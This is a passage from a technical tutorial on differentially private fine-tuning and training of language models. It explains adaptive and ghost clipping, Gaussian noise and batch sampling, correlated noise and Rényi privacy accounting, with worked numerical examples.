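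*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate private measurement by using the slack, which is the gap between C and the length of a gradient shorter than C. It attaches a few extra coordinates to each clipped gradient to encode this slack. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.6 leaves room for extra coordinates of total length up to 0.8, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The extended vector's length is still at most C, so the sensitivity and the privacy cost are the same as in plain DP-SGD. After the vectors are summed and noise is added, the extra coordinates give a rough estimate of the share of gradients shorter than C/5, 2C/5 and so on, which SlaClip uses to set the next C.

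The method also changes its target during training. Late in training, many gradients become very short, so a rule that always follows the median would keep lowering C and clip the remaining informative gradients harder. Zou and colleagues found that SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy among private methods in every setting they compared. The benefit for language-model fine-tuning is uncertain, because there is little slack to measure if the best C clips almost every gradient, as Li and colleagues found.

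No single value transfers everywhere. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that reusing one combination of C and batch size across tasks can hurt performance, especially when moving between loose and tight privacy. A few symptoms help with diagnosis:

- If the program clips almost no gradients, C is too high. Lowering it to just above the longest typical gradient reduces the noise and leaves the signal almost intact.
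- If it clips nearly all gradients and training is slow, the learning rate is the first thing to raise. A higher C would increase the signal and the noise together.
- If the loss falls on typical text but stays high on unusual text, such as a minority language, clipping bias is a likely cause. A higher C or a larger batch may help.

The share of clipped gradients is also computed from the private data, so a developer who publishes it in the training logs, or uses it to tune C, should account for that in the privacy budget.

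### Why per-example gradients are expensive

An ordinary backward pass computes the sum of the gradients over the batch without forming each example's gradient separately. The graphics processor (GPU) gets much of its speed from handling all the examples in one set of matrix multiplications.

Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient. One gradient of GPT-2 small takes 0.5 GB in the usual four-byte format, so storing all 1,024 gradients in a typical batch for private fine-tuning would take about 500 GB. The gradients of the word-embedding matrix alone, which has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers, take 1.5 GB for ten examples. A program can process the examples one at a time instead, but Lee and Kifer put the slowdown at up to two orders of magnitude.

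The way out is that clipping needs only the lengths of the gradients and the final clipped sum.

### Getting the lengths without the gradients

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows how to compute the length of each example's gradient for a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Let a be the layer's input for one example, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is the matrix of all products of an entry of e with an entry of a, and its length is ‖a‖ · ‖e‖. For a = (3, 4) and e = (1, 2, 2), the gradient has six entries and length 5 × 3 = 15.

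Training already computes a and e, so for layers of width p, the extra work is about 1/p of the work in the backward pass. The squared lengths of the layers' gradients add up to the squared length of the whole gradient.

Lee and Kifer turned this into a complete method, fast gradient clipping, which also covers attention and recurrent layers. The method runs one backward pass and computes the length ‖g‖ of each example's gradient. It then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖), treats these factors as constants and runs a second backward pass on the weighted sum. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients, so the result is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. With batches of 128, this was 54 to 94 times faster than processing examples one at a time.

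Goodfellow's formula fails for sequences because the same weight matrix acts on every token. The gradient for a sequence of T tokens is a sum of T products, which can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose two tokens have the same input a = (3, 4) but opposite errors, (1, 2, 2) and (−1, −2, −2). Each token's gradient has length 15, but their sum is zero. Fast gradient clipping therefore builds the full gradient of each sequence, one layer at a time, which takes a lot of memory for a large embedding matrix.

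Li and colleagues found a way to avoid building it. Their method, ghost clipping, uses the identity

‖gradient‖² = Σⱼ Σₖ (aⱼ · aₖ)(eⱼ · eₖ),

where j and k each run over the T tokens and the dots are inner products. The program fills one T × T table with the inner products of the inputs and another with those of the errors, multiplies them entry by entry and adds everything up. For the two tokens above, this gives 225 − 225 − 225 + 225 = 0, as it should. With T = 1 the identity reduces to Goodfellow's formula.

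For GPT-2's embedding matrix, the two tables hold about 2.1 million numbers per sequence at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, while the gradient holds 38 million. In tests with sequences of 100 tokens, ghost clipping used about a third of the memory of the Opacus library and only slightly more than non-private training. Opacus could not fit even one example in memory when training GPT-2 large on a 24 GB GPU. Ghost clipping gives the same result as ordinary clipping, apart from rounding, so the privacy analysis does not change.

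### Long sequences and randomised clipping

The tables grow with the square of the sequence length. Beyond a certain length, building each example's gradient takes less memory, and some implementations pick whichever option needs less for each layer. For the largest linear layers in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which have 8,192 × 2,048 weights, that length is about 2,900 tokens.

In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) introduce DP-SGD-RC, which saves memory on long sequences by estimating the gradient length. It multiplies the errors by a random matrix with k columns before combining them with the inputs. The result is much smaller than the true gradient, but its squared length is the same on average. They found k = 32 sufficient. The next table applies their memory formulas to one sequence and one 8,192 × 2,048 layer.

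| Method | Extra numbers to store | At 1,024 tokens | At 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | p × d | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2T² | 2.1 million | 33.6 million |
| DP-SGD-RC, k = 32 | kT + pk | 0.3 million | 0.4 million |

Here p and d are the dimensions of the layer. At 4,096 tokens, measured peak memory for this layer fell by about 39%, much less than expected from the table, because the inputs and errors take up most of the remaining memory. The number of arithmetic operations fell by 98%.

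Random estimates complicate the privacy proof. With k = 32, the standard deviation of the estimated squared length can reach 25% of the true value. If the estimate is too low, the program shrinks the gradient too little and its length exceeds C. The sensitivity is therefore random, and Ullah and colleagues derive an accountant that averages over its worst-case distribution. For ε = 0.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier had to rise from 4.073 to 4.354, or about 7%. A standard accountant given the settings of a DP-SGD-RC run would understate ε.

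Model quality changed little. At ε = 2, the Llama model classified 95.6% of BBC news articles correctly with DP-SGD-RC and 94.1% with exact clipping, but DP-SGD-RC was slightly worse on summarisation and question answering. At ε = 0.7, accuracy on the BBC articles was 64% with DP-SGD-RC and 67% with exact clipping, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of 5 to 7 points over three runs.

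### Tied input and output embeddings

Adding up squared gradient lengths layer by layer assumes that every parameter belongs to one layer. This assumption fails for many language models because they use weight tying, in which the same matrix turns input tokens into vectors and turns the final vectors into next-token scores. Li and colleagues state their layer-by-layer method for networks without shared parameters.

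Let g_in be the part of the shared matrix's gradient that comes from the input side and g_out the part from the output side. The true squared length is

‖g_in + g_out‖² = ‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2⟨g_in, g_out⟩,

where the last term is twice the inner product of the two parts. A program that treats them as separate layers omits it. If the parts have lengths 0.6 and 0.8 and point the same way, the program computes a length of 1.0 when the true length is 1.4. With C = 1 it leaves the gradient alone, and the sensitivity is 40% higher than the accountant assumes. The omission can make the true length at most √2 times the computed one, so the damage is limited, but the stated ε is wrong.

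El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and its smaller version, DistilGPT2, to classify short texts at ε = 3. With exact clipping of the full gradients, untying the matrices raised accuracy on film reviews from 80.6% to 83.2% for DistilGPT2 and from 78.4% to 81.5% for GPT-2. Ghost clipping then gave the same accuracy as ordinary clipping and cut DistilGPT2's peak memory from 14.3 GB to 4.7 GB.

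They also kept the matrices tied and computed the missing term exactly. Training DistilGPT2 then took 877 minutes instead of 110, because their code built both gradients for every example. They write that they know of no way to avoid this, but there seems to be one in the algebra of ghost clipping. The inner product ⟨g_in, g_out⟩ is also a sum over pairs of tokens, and each pair needs only two numbers. One is the inner product of the error vector at the input position with the final vector at the output position. The other is the error in the output score of the input token, which the program can look up. Two more T × T tables should therefore be enough, and the eightfold slowdown seems to come from their implementation.

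The accuracy gain from untying needs confirmation. Without privacy, the tied and untied versions of each model had the same average accuracy and the same spread over five runs, to two decimal places. That is surprising for models that differ by 38.6 million trainable parameters, so it is worth checking whether the untied matrices really trained separately in those runs. El Mais and colleagues also caution that two small models do not show how large the effect would be in larger ones. The missing term, however, affects any model with tied embeddings, so anyone using ghost clipping should untie the matrices, freeze the shared one or make sure that the code includes the term.

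## Adding Gaussian noise and sampling the batches

Clipping limits how far one example can move the summed gradient, and Gaussian noise then hides a movement of that size. Choosing the batch at random strengthens the protection because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the example. The guarantee depends on how the program draws the batch, how much noise it adds and what it divides the noisy sum by.

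### One full step

Before training, the developer fixes the clipping norm C, the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the expected batch size B, which is q times the number of examples N. The program then repeats the same six operations at every step:

1. Include each of the N examples in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch and clip it to length C.
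3. Add up the clipped gradients to get the sum S.
4. Draw a noise vector z with one entry per parameter, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, and add it to S.
5. Divide S + z by B.
6. Update the parameters, for plain SGD by subtracting the result times the learning rate.

Suppose N = 400 and q = 0.01, so B = 4, and the program draws the three examples from the clipping table, whose clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 2.0). With C = 1 and σ = 0.6, the noise might be (−0.5, 0.3). The noisy sum is then (−0.2, 2.3), and dividing by B gives (−0.05, 0.575). The noise has reversed the sign of the first entry, which is common with such a small batch. In about 1.8% of steps the batch is empty, and the program must still make an update from the noise alone, because skipping the step would reveal that the batch was empty.

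The program adds noise once per step, to the sum of the clipped gradients. In the first online version of their paper, Abadi and colleagues put the noise term inside the sum in Algorithm 1. A program that followed this formula literally would add a fresh noise vector for every example, making the total noise √B times too large, or 32 times for a batch of 1,024. This mistake does not weaken privacy, but it can make a model untrainable. Abadi and colleagues corrected the formula in the October 2016 version.

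Step 6 can use any optimiser. If Adam computes its running averages only from the noisy gradients, its updates are post-processing and don't increase the privacy loss. Momentum, weight decay and averaging several checkpoints are also post-processing. Updating the averages from the gradients before noise is added, or lowering the learning rate whenever the loss on the private data stops falling, would use the private data again and need its own share of the privacy budget.

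When noise dominates every entry of the gradient, Adam's estimate of each entry's size mostly reflects noise. Because this noise has the same standard deviation for every parameter, Adam loses much of its ability to give parameters different step sizes.

### Why the divisor must be a fixed number

The program should not divide by the number of examples that actually entered the batch, because that number depends on the private data. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua et al., 2024) makes the same point in its description of the algorithm. If the program does divide by it, an attacker who sees an update to a large model can often work out the batch size from the update's length. With a billion parameters, the length of the noise vector varies by only about 0.002% from one draw to the next, while a divisor of 1,025 instead of 1,024 shortens it by 0.1%. The standard analysis of sampling assumes that the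 batch size stays secret.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that even dividing by qN can weaken the guarantee. Under add/remove adjacency the two datasets have different sizes, so a program that computes N from the private data uses a slightly different divisor for each. In some of the cases they calculated, an attacker who misses half of the members has a false-positive rate below 0.2, although the standard analysis gives a lower bound above 0.4.

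The Opacus library has changed how it computes the divisor for the noisy gradient sum. Version 0.13.0 used the actual batch size, versions 0.14.0 to 1.4 used the expected batch size qN, and version 1.5 rounds qN down to a whole number. Rounding usually gives two datasets that differ by one example the same divisor, but it widens the difference when qN reaches a new whole number. With q = 0.01, datasets of 99,999 and 100,000 examples give divisors of 999 and 1,000, a difference of 0.1%, compared with 0.001% without rounding.

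This leak mainly concerns the size of the dataset, and Wang and colleagues ran their audits on small datasets, so it is probably not the largest risk in most projects. The developer can easily avoid it by fixing B before training, because the divisor is then the same for both datasets and the division is post-processing. The problem does not arise under zero-out adjacency, where N does not change.

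### The noise-batch ratio

An example can move the sum by at most C, while the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σC. Their ratio is 1/σ whatever the value of C, so the privacy of a step depends on σ and not on C. With *VaultGemma*'s σ of 0.6143, the ratio is 1.63. Suppose an attacker knew that a particular sequence would be in the batch if it was in the data. To tell whether it was in the data, the attacker would have to distinguish two normal distributions 1.63 standard deviations apart, which is not very hard. Much of the protection comes from sampling, because each sequence enters a batch only about once in 24,500 steps.

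The amount of noise that reaches the model depends on the noise-batch ratio σ/B. For VaultGemma, which has an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, the ratio is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about a millionth of the clipping norm C.

However, there are a billion such entries. A vector of d independent entries with standard deviation s has a length of about s√d, and the square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the noise in VaultGemma's summed gradient is about 19,400 C long. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 0.04 C. Without noise, the averaged gradient is at most C long and usually much shorter, because the examples' gradients point in different directions.

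With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the noise in the average would have a norm of about 19C, at least 19 times that of the gradient. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because a smaller batch includes each sequence less often and needs less noise for the same ε. By a rough calculation, σ could fall to about 0.4 for the same number of steps, but the noise norm would still be about 12C.

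Almost all of the noise lies at right angles to the gradient, and its component along the gradient has a standard deviation of only σC/B, or 0.0006 C for a batch of 1,024. The noise does harm by pushing the parameters in directions where the loss curves upwards. This harm grows with the square of both the noise length and the learning rate, so the developer has to lower the learning rate and the model learns more slowly. A larger batch reduces the noise itself but requires computing more gradients.

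### Random batches on machines that need fixed ones

Poisson subsampling includes each example in a batch independently with probability q. This independence allows simple and strong privacy accounting, but it also makes the batch size vary. For an expected batch size of B, the standard deviation is about √B, which is 32 for an expected batch of 1,024 and 720 for VaultGemma's.

Accelerators handle batches of varying size badly. Compilers such as XLA, which Google's frameworks use, translate a training step into machine code for inputs of one shape, so a batch of a different size triggers another compilation. Google's TPU chips require fixed shapes for every operation.

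Chua, Kumar and colleagues used truncated Poisson subsampling to produce batches of a fixed size. The program first draws a Poisson batch. If the batch is smaller than the fixed size, the program fills the empty slots with dummy examples of weight zero. If it is larger, the program keeps a random subset of the fixed size.

Padding is harmless because it adds zeros to the sum, but truncation can increase the sum's sensitivity. If five examples are sampled for four slots, removing one that had a slot makes room for the one left out. The sum then loses one clipped gradient and gains another, so it can change by as much as 2C.

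The simplest remedy is to make truncation so rare that δ can include its effect. Chua, Kumar and colleagues add T(1 + e^ε)Ψ to δ, where T is the number of steps and Ψ the probability that a batch overflows. For example, VaultGemma's 2,048 chips each process 4 examples at a time, 64 times per update, which gives 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 slots. That is 6,299 slots, or almost nine standard deviations, above the expected batch size. The chance of overflow is about 10⁻¹⁸ per step, so the extra δ over 100,000 steps is about 10⁻¹², roughly a hundredth of the stated δ. On average only 1.2% of the slots hold padding, consistent with the team's figure of less than 2%.

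The same margin wastes a larger share of the computation when batches are small. An expected batch of 1,024 would need about 1,312 slots, of which 22% would be empty on average. If the developer allows only 1,075 slots, about 5% of batches overflow, a probability far too large to add to δ. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) derives an accountant for this case that applies the doubled sensitivity only to the share of steps where the batch can overflow and the ordinary sensitivity to the rest. The result depends on N, which is public under zero-out adjacency. Under add/remove adjacency, Ganesh advises against combining the result with other private computations because of this dependence.

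A newer method removes the doubled sensitivity. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, add a random number of dummy examples to the batch before truncating it. The number comes from a fixed public distribution, so an observer who sees the total cannot tell whether an extra entry is a person or a dummy. In their proof, a removed example is replaced by a dummy rather than by someone else's data, so the sum changes by at most C.

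With a well-chosen distribution, the method increased the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which would be about 32 for a batch of 1,024. At the same share of real examples per batch, its privacy loss was significantly lower than that of plain truncation under Ganesh's analysis. The method also suits training across many phones, where the server can count the messages it receives.

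Poisson subsampling also leaves some examples out of training entirely. If VaultGemma's training set had about 12.7 billion sequences, training ran for 4.1 epochs and about 1.7% of the sequences never entered a batch. After one epoch the share would be 37%. In experiments on advertising data, Chua, Kumar and colleagues found that leaving out examples seemed to hurt ordinary training but not private training, where truncated Poisson batches did about as well as shuffled ones at the same σ. Many projects still shuffle the data but compute ε as if they had used Poisson subsampling, an error that has to be checked for separately.

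### Splitting the noise across accumulation steps

Few machines can hold half a million sequences at once, so gradient accumulation processes the batch in pieces and updates the parameters only after the last one. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) uses it for a much smaller effective batch of 1,024 dialogues, split into 64 pieces of 16. The tutorial's software calibrates the noise to the accumulated gradient.

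The program can add all the noise at the end or add a share to each piece of the batch, as VaultGemma's did. Because the variances of independent noise add up, not the standard deviations, each of 64 pieces needs noise with a standard deviation of σC/√64 = σC/8, which is 0.0768 C for VaultGemma. The total variance is then 64 × 0.0768² C² = 0.377 C², which gives the intended standard deviation of 0.614 C.

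Two plausible mistakes give very different results:

| Noise added to each of 64 pieces | Noise in the total | Effective σ for VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| σC/8 (correct) | σC | 0.614 |
| σC (full noise every time) | 8σC | 4.9 |
| σC/64 (divided by 64 instead of 8) | σC/8 | 0.077 |

Adding the full noise to every piece reduces accuracy but keeps the privacy guarantee. Dividing the noise's standard deviation by 64 nearly destroys the guarantee, because one example can then move the total by 13 standard deviations of the noise. The accountant would still report ε = 2, since it only uses the σ in the configuration file. Even with the correct split, one example can move a single piece's sum by 13 standard deviations of that piece's noise, so the program must not log or publish the partial sums.

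Training on several machines can lead to a similar mistake, which *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* gives as an example of how noise ends up too small. If each of 16 machines adds the noise meant for the global average to its own local average, averaging the 16 results shrinks the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 4.

Implementations can also generate the noise incorrectly. *Tight Auditing* points to an official example for the JAX framework that reused one random seed for different groups of parameters. If two groups of the same shape receive identical noise, subtracting one update from the other cancels the noise.

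Implausibly good results should raise suspicion. The faulty program in *Debugging Differential Privacy* was reported to reach 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, a privacy guarantee about 30 times better than the state of the art, and its developers had to increase the noise. A simple test is to set all gradients to zero, run one step on the real hardware and measure the standard deviation of the noisy gradient's entries before the optimiser uses them. The result should equal σC/B. A million entries are enough to detect an error of well under 1%, and comparing the noise across parameter groups reveals reused seeds.

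### Noise that partly cancels across steps

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, so after n steps with a constant learning rate, the noise accumulated in the parameters has a standard deviation proportional to √n. Methods with correlated noise subtract part of the earlier noise at later steps. Names for these methods include matrix factorisation mechanisms and DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader).

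*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) presents the simplest version of correlated noise, which replaces the noise z_t at step t with z_t − λz_{t−1}, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each earlier noise vector then has a weight of only 1 − λ in the running total.

However, an attacker can undo the cancellation by adding λ times the previous output, λ² times the one before that, and so on to the current output. This leaves only the fresh noise z_t, but the sum also contains earlier gradients with weights λ, λ² and so on. An example used in one step therefore affects many of these sums. Its total influence is C/√(1 − λ²) instead of C, so the noise has to grow by the same factor.

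This trade-off is still worthwhile over long runs. For 10,000 steps and λ = 0.99, each noise vector must be 7.1 times larger, which makes individual gradients noisier, but the noise in their sum, which determines the model, falls from 100 σC to about 10 σC. This calculation assumes that each example takes part once and that random sampling gives no benefit.

That assumption describes training on users' phones fairly well, since the server cannot choose phones at random when many are offline. Google used correlated noise there, for what it described as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee. In a data centre, where Poisson subsampling is possible, correlated noise has a smaller advantage. Pillutla and colleagues report that it improves little or not at all on DP-SGD when training runs for many epochs under strong privacy,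 such as μ ≤ 1. The gain is larger with weak privacy or few epochs, where sampling helps less.

The two techniques can also be combined. Banded methods cancel noise only over a window of b steps. If the program splits the data into b blocks and samples from each block in turn, no example appears twice within a window, and the privacy analysis reduces to that of DP-SGD. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) extends the approach to a more flexible sampling scheme and to fixed batch sizes with padding and truncation. Pillutla and colleagues recommend banded noise with block sampling as the default in data centres, but noted in 2025 that no major training platform supported this sampling directly.

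Storing past noise also takes a lot of memory. A window of 64 steps requires 63 stored noise vectors, each as large as the model, or about 250 GB for a billion parameters at four bytes each. *DP-λCGD* (2026) avoids this storage by cancelling only the previous step's noise, which it regenerates from the saved state of the random number generator. For larger models, its running time was within 2% of DP-SGD's. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) extends the idea to longer windows and adds a setting γ, where 0 gives DP-SGD and 1 fully cancels the previous step's noise.

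Smaller errors in the running total do not always produce a better model, as the experiments in *DP-λCGD* also show. The theory assumes that the parameters depend linearly on the gradients, which is true of SGD but not of Adam. Pillutla and colleagues found that noise designed for plain sums works very well with Adam anyway, but they list a theory for this as an open problem. For a language model trained in a data centre at ε of about 1 or 2, independent noise with large Poisson batches, as in VaultGemma, is the sensible starting point. Correlated noise is worth testing at larger ε and is the better choice when nobody can enforce random sampling.

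## Adding up the privacy budget with Rényi differential privacy

The privacy accountant converts the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T into a single pair of ε and δ. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) gives a much smaller total ε than adding up the ε of every step. A reader can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

### The privacy loss and why adding up ε is wasteful

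Suppose that an attacker sees the noisy gradient sum y from one step and wants to know whether Jane's sequence was in the training data. Let P be the distribution of the sum with her sequence and Q the distribution without it. The privacy loss is

Z = ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

If Z = 0, y is no evidence of whether the data included her sequence. If Z = 0.69, y is about twice as likely with her sequence as without it. The noise is random, so y and Z are random too. A step is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets, Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

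That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The exact condition, given in Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), is that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) is at most δ. Under the exact condition, a loss of ε + 0.1 counts as only 0.095 of a failure.

When a step uses the whole dataset, Jane's sequence is certainly in the batch. If the noise is Gaussian with σ = 4, then along the direction of her clipped gradient, P and Q are normal distributions with centres C apart and a standard deviation of 4C. The logarithm of their ratio is linear in y, so Z is also normal, with mean ρ = 1/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. For σ = 4, the mean is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so Z exceeds 1.10 about once in 100,000 steps. The step therefore satisfies ε = 1.10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

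Adding up this guarantee over 100 such steps gives ε = 110 and δ = 10⁻³. That total is for a run in which every step had its one-in-100,000 worst draw of the noise. Because the steps are independent, the total loss is normal with mean 3.1 and standard deviation 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. It exceeds 13.8 with probability 10⁻⁵, so the true ε is at most 13.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The average loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the spread grows only with its square root, because lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel.

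Steinke makes the same point about Laplace noise, which has a strict maximum loss at each step. The loss reaches that maximum in all of k releases only if the noise is positive every time, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or less than one in a billion for 30 releases. Simply adding the maximum losses gives this event as much weight as likely ones.

### Rényi divergence

PLD accountants use the cancellation by numerically computing the whole distribution of the total privacy loss. They often give a smaller ε than RDP, which keeps only an exponential average of the loss. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela, 2022) reports this difference for individual examples.

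The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) · ln E_Q[(P(y)/Q(y))^α] = 1/(α−1) · ln E_P[e^((α−1)Z)].

E_Q and E_P are averages over outcomes y drawn from Q and from P. The second form shows that the divergence becomes the ordinary average of Z as α approaches 1. A larger α gives more weight to the rare large losses, and in the limit of infinite α the divergence equals the largest possible loss, which is the ε of differential privacy with δ = 0.

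*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines privacy with this quantity. A procedure has a Rényi bound of r at order α if D_α between its output distributions on any two adjacent datasets is at most r. The bound varies with α, so a procedure's guarantee is a curve. The definition also excludes a procedure that publishes a random record outright with a tiny probability, because publishing the record gives an infinite loss, and an infinite loss with any nonzero probability makes the divergence infinite.

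The cost of a Gaussian step follows in two lines. For a normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(sZ) is e^(sm + s²v/2). Putting in s = α−1, m = ρ and v = 2ρ gives the exponent

(α−1)ρ + (α−1)²ρ = α(α−1)ρ,

and dividing by α−1 leaves αρ, so

r(α) = α/(2σ²).

At σ = 4 and α = 20, the cost of a step that certainly includes the record is 20/32 = 0.625.

### Why the costs add

Rényi divergences at the same order α add up across training steps. If two steps use independent noise, the total privacy loss is Z₁ + Z₂, and the average of e^((α−1)(Z₁+Z₂)) is the product of the averages for each step. The logarithm in the Rényi divergence turns this product into a sum. T identical steps therefore have a total Rényi divergence of T · r(α), regardless of how many epochs they span.

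Mironov's proof also covers DP-SGD, where each step depends on the earlier ones. The average for the second step stays within its bound whatever the outcome of the first step, so that bound can be factored out before averaging over the first step.

The steps don't have to be identical. If the developer changes σ halfway through, or uses some of the privacy budget to estimate gradient lengths for setting C, the accountant adds the parts' Rényi privacy bounds separately at each order α (2, 3 and so on), never across orders.

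Abadi and colleagues had already used this additivity in 2016 in their moments accountant, which tracks the logarithm of the average of e^(λZ) for a range of whole numbers λ. With λ = α−1, this log moment is (α−1) times the Rényi divergence of order α, so the two methods use the same calculation. Abadi and colleagues write α for the log moment, not for the order.

### How sampling lowers the cost

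In *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) calculated how much Poisson subsampling reduces the Rényi privacy loss of a step.

Their proof reduces a model of any size to a problem on a line:

1. Suppose the attacker knows which other examples are in the batch. This can only help the attacker, so a bound for this case holds in general. The sum of the other clipped gradients is then a known constant, which the attacker can subtract.
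2. What remains is noise alone if Jane's sequence is not in the dataset. If it is, her clipped gradient is added with probability q.
3. Rotate the coordinates so that her gradient lies along the first axis. The noise is equally spread in every direction, so the rotation does not change it, and all other coordinates have the same distribution with and without her.
4. A gradient shorter than C is harder to detect than one of length C, so take the length to be C and use C as the unit of length.

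The analysis of each step reduces to comparing two one-dimensional distributions. Without a given person's sequence, the outcome follows N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². With it, the outcome follows the mixture (1−q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²). Neither distribution depends on the number of parameters, so at equal σ, sampling rate q and number of steps T, a model with a billion parameters has the same privacy loss as a model with one.

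The guarantee must hold in both directions, but Mironov and colleagues proved that the divergence of the mixture from N(0, σ²) is always at least as large as the reverse. Only that direction needs computing. Call A_α the average over N(0, σ²) of the ratio of the two densities, raised to the power α. The ratio is (1−q) + q·e^((2z−1)/(2σ²)). When α is a whole number, the binomial theorem expands its power into α+1 terms, each with an exact average:

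A_α = Σ C(α,k) · (1−q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^((k²−k)/(2σ²)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, α.

Here C(α,k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k items from α, and has nothing to do with the clipping norm. The Rényi cost of one step is

r(α) = ln(A_α)/(α−1).

For fractional α, an infinite series replaces the sum, and accounting software evaluates it as easily. When q = 1, only the k = α term is nonzero, and r(α) is again α/(2σ²).

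Without the last factor, the terms would add up to exactly 1, since they would be the expansion of ((1−q) + q)^α. That factor is 1 for k = 0 and k = 1, so only the terms from k = 2 upwards add any cost, and each of these contains at least q². When σ is large and q small, the term k = 2 dominates and

r(α) ≈ q² · α/(2σ²).

Sampling 1% of the data therefore cuts the privacy loss per step by a factor of about 10,000, while the number of steps per epoch rises only from 1 to 100.

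The benefit of sampling disappears at high orders. In the last term of the sum, e^((α²−α)/(2σ²)) outweighs q^α once α−1 exceeds 2σ²·ln(1/q). For q = 0.01 and σ = 4, that happens near α = 148. The privacy loss per step is about 0.0005 at α = 140 and about 1.6 at α = 200. High orders give most of their weight to the rare case in which the batch contains the record and the noise happens to favour the attacker, and sampling hides nothing in that case.

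Mironov and colleagues also give a bound that needs no sum,

r(α) ≤ 2q²α/σ²,

which holds if q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4 and α is small enough. With L = ln(1 + 1/(q(α−1))), the two conditions on α are

α ≤ σ²L/2 − 2 ln σ, and

α ≤ (σ²L²/2 − ln 5 − 2 ln σ)/(L + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²)).

This bound is about four times the approximation above. It is useful in proofs but a poor way to set the noise for a real run. The σ of 0.614 in *VaultGemma* is far outside the bound's conditions, and even for q = 0.01 and σ = 4 the bound holds only up to α = 14. A computer can evaluate the exact sum in less than a second, so there is little reason to use anything else for that purpose.

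### Converting the cost to ε and δ

Suppose that the whole run has Rényi cost R at order α. Markov's inequality says that a positive random quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. Applied to e^((α−1)Z), it gives

Pr[Z > ε] ≤ e^((α−1)(R−ε)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives Mironov's conversion:

ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α−1).

The first term, R, rises with α, while the second falls because higher orders control the tail of the privacy loss better. The accountant computes ε at many orders and reports the smallest value. Choosing the order afterwards is valid because the run satisfies the bound at every order simultaneously.

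The search must cover enough orders. Abadi and colleagues found that checking λ up to 32, which means α up to 33, was sufficient for their settings. For a single epoch at q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, stopping at α = 33 gives ε = 0.37, whereas α = 140 gives 0.13. The higher figure is still a valid bound, but it is looser than necessary. If the best order is at the edge of the accountant's list, the developer should extend the list.

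Markov's inequality treats every loss above ε as a complete failure. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, started from the exact condition instead, under which a loss just above ε counts for little, and obtained

ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α−1) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(α)/(α−1).

Both new terms are negative, so the result is smaller at every order. Borja Balle and colleagues reached the same formula in another 2020 paper. Shahab Asoodeh and colleagues derived the best possible conversion from the cost at a single order, but it has no simple formula. When Canonne and colleagues implemented it, the results were very similar to those of the simpler formula, and it was numerically unstable for small δ, so the simpler formula is the practical choice.

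### The 2016 example in full

Abadi and colleagues illustrated their accountant with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs. At α = 20, the terms of the sum that add to the cost are these:

| k | C(20,k) · 0.99^(20−k) · 0.01^k | e^((k²−k)/32) | Added to A₂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01586 | 1.0645 | 0.0010226 |
| 3 | 0.000961 | 1.2062 | 0.0001982 |
| 4 | 0.0000413 | 1.4550 | 0.0000188 |
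| 5 | 0.0000013 | 1.8682 | 0.0000012 |

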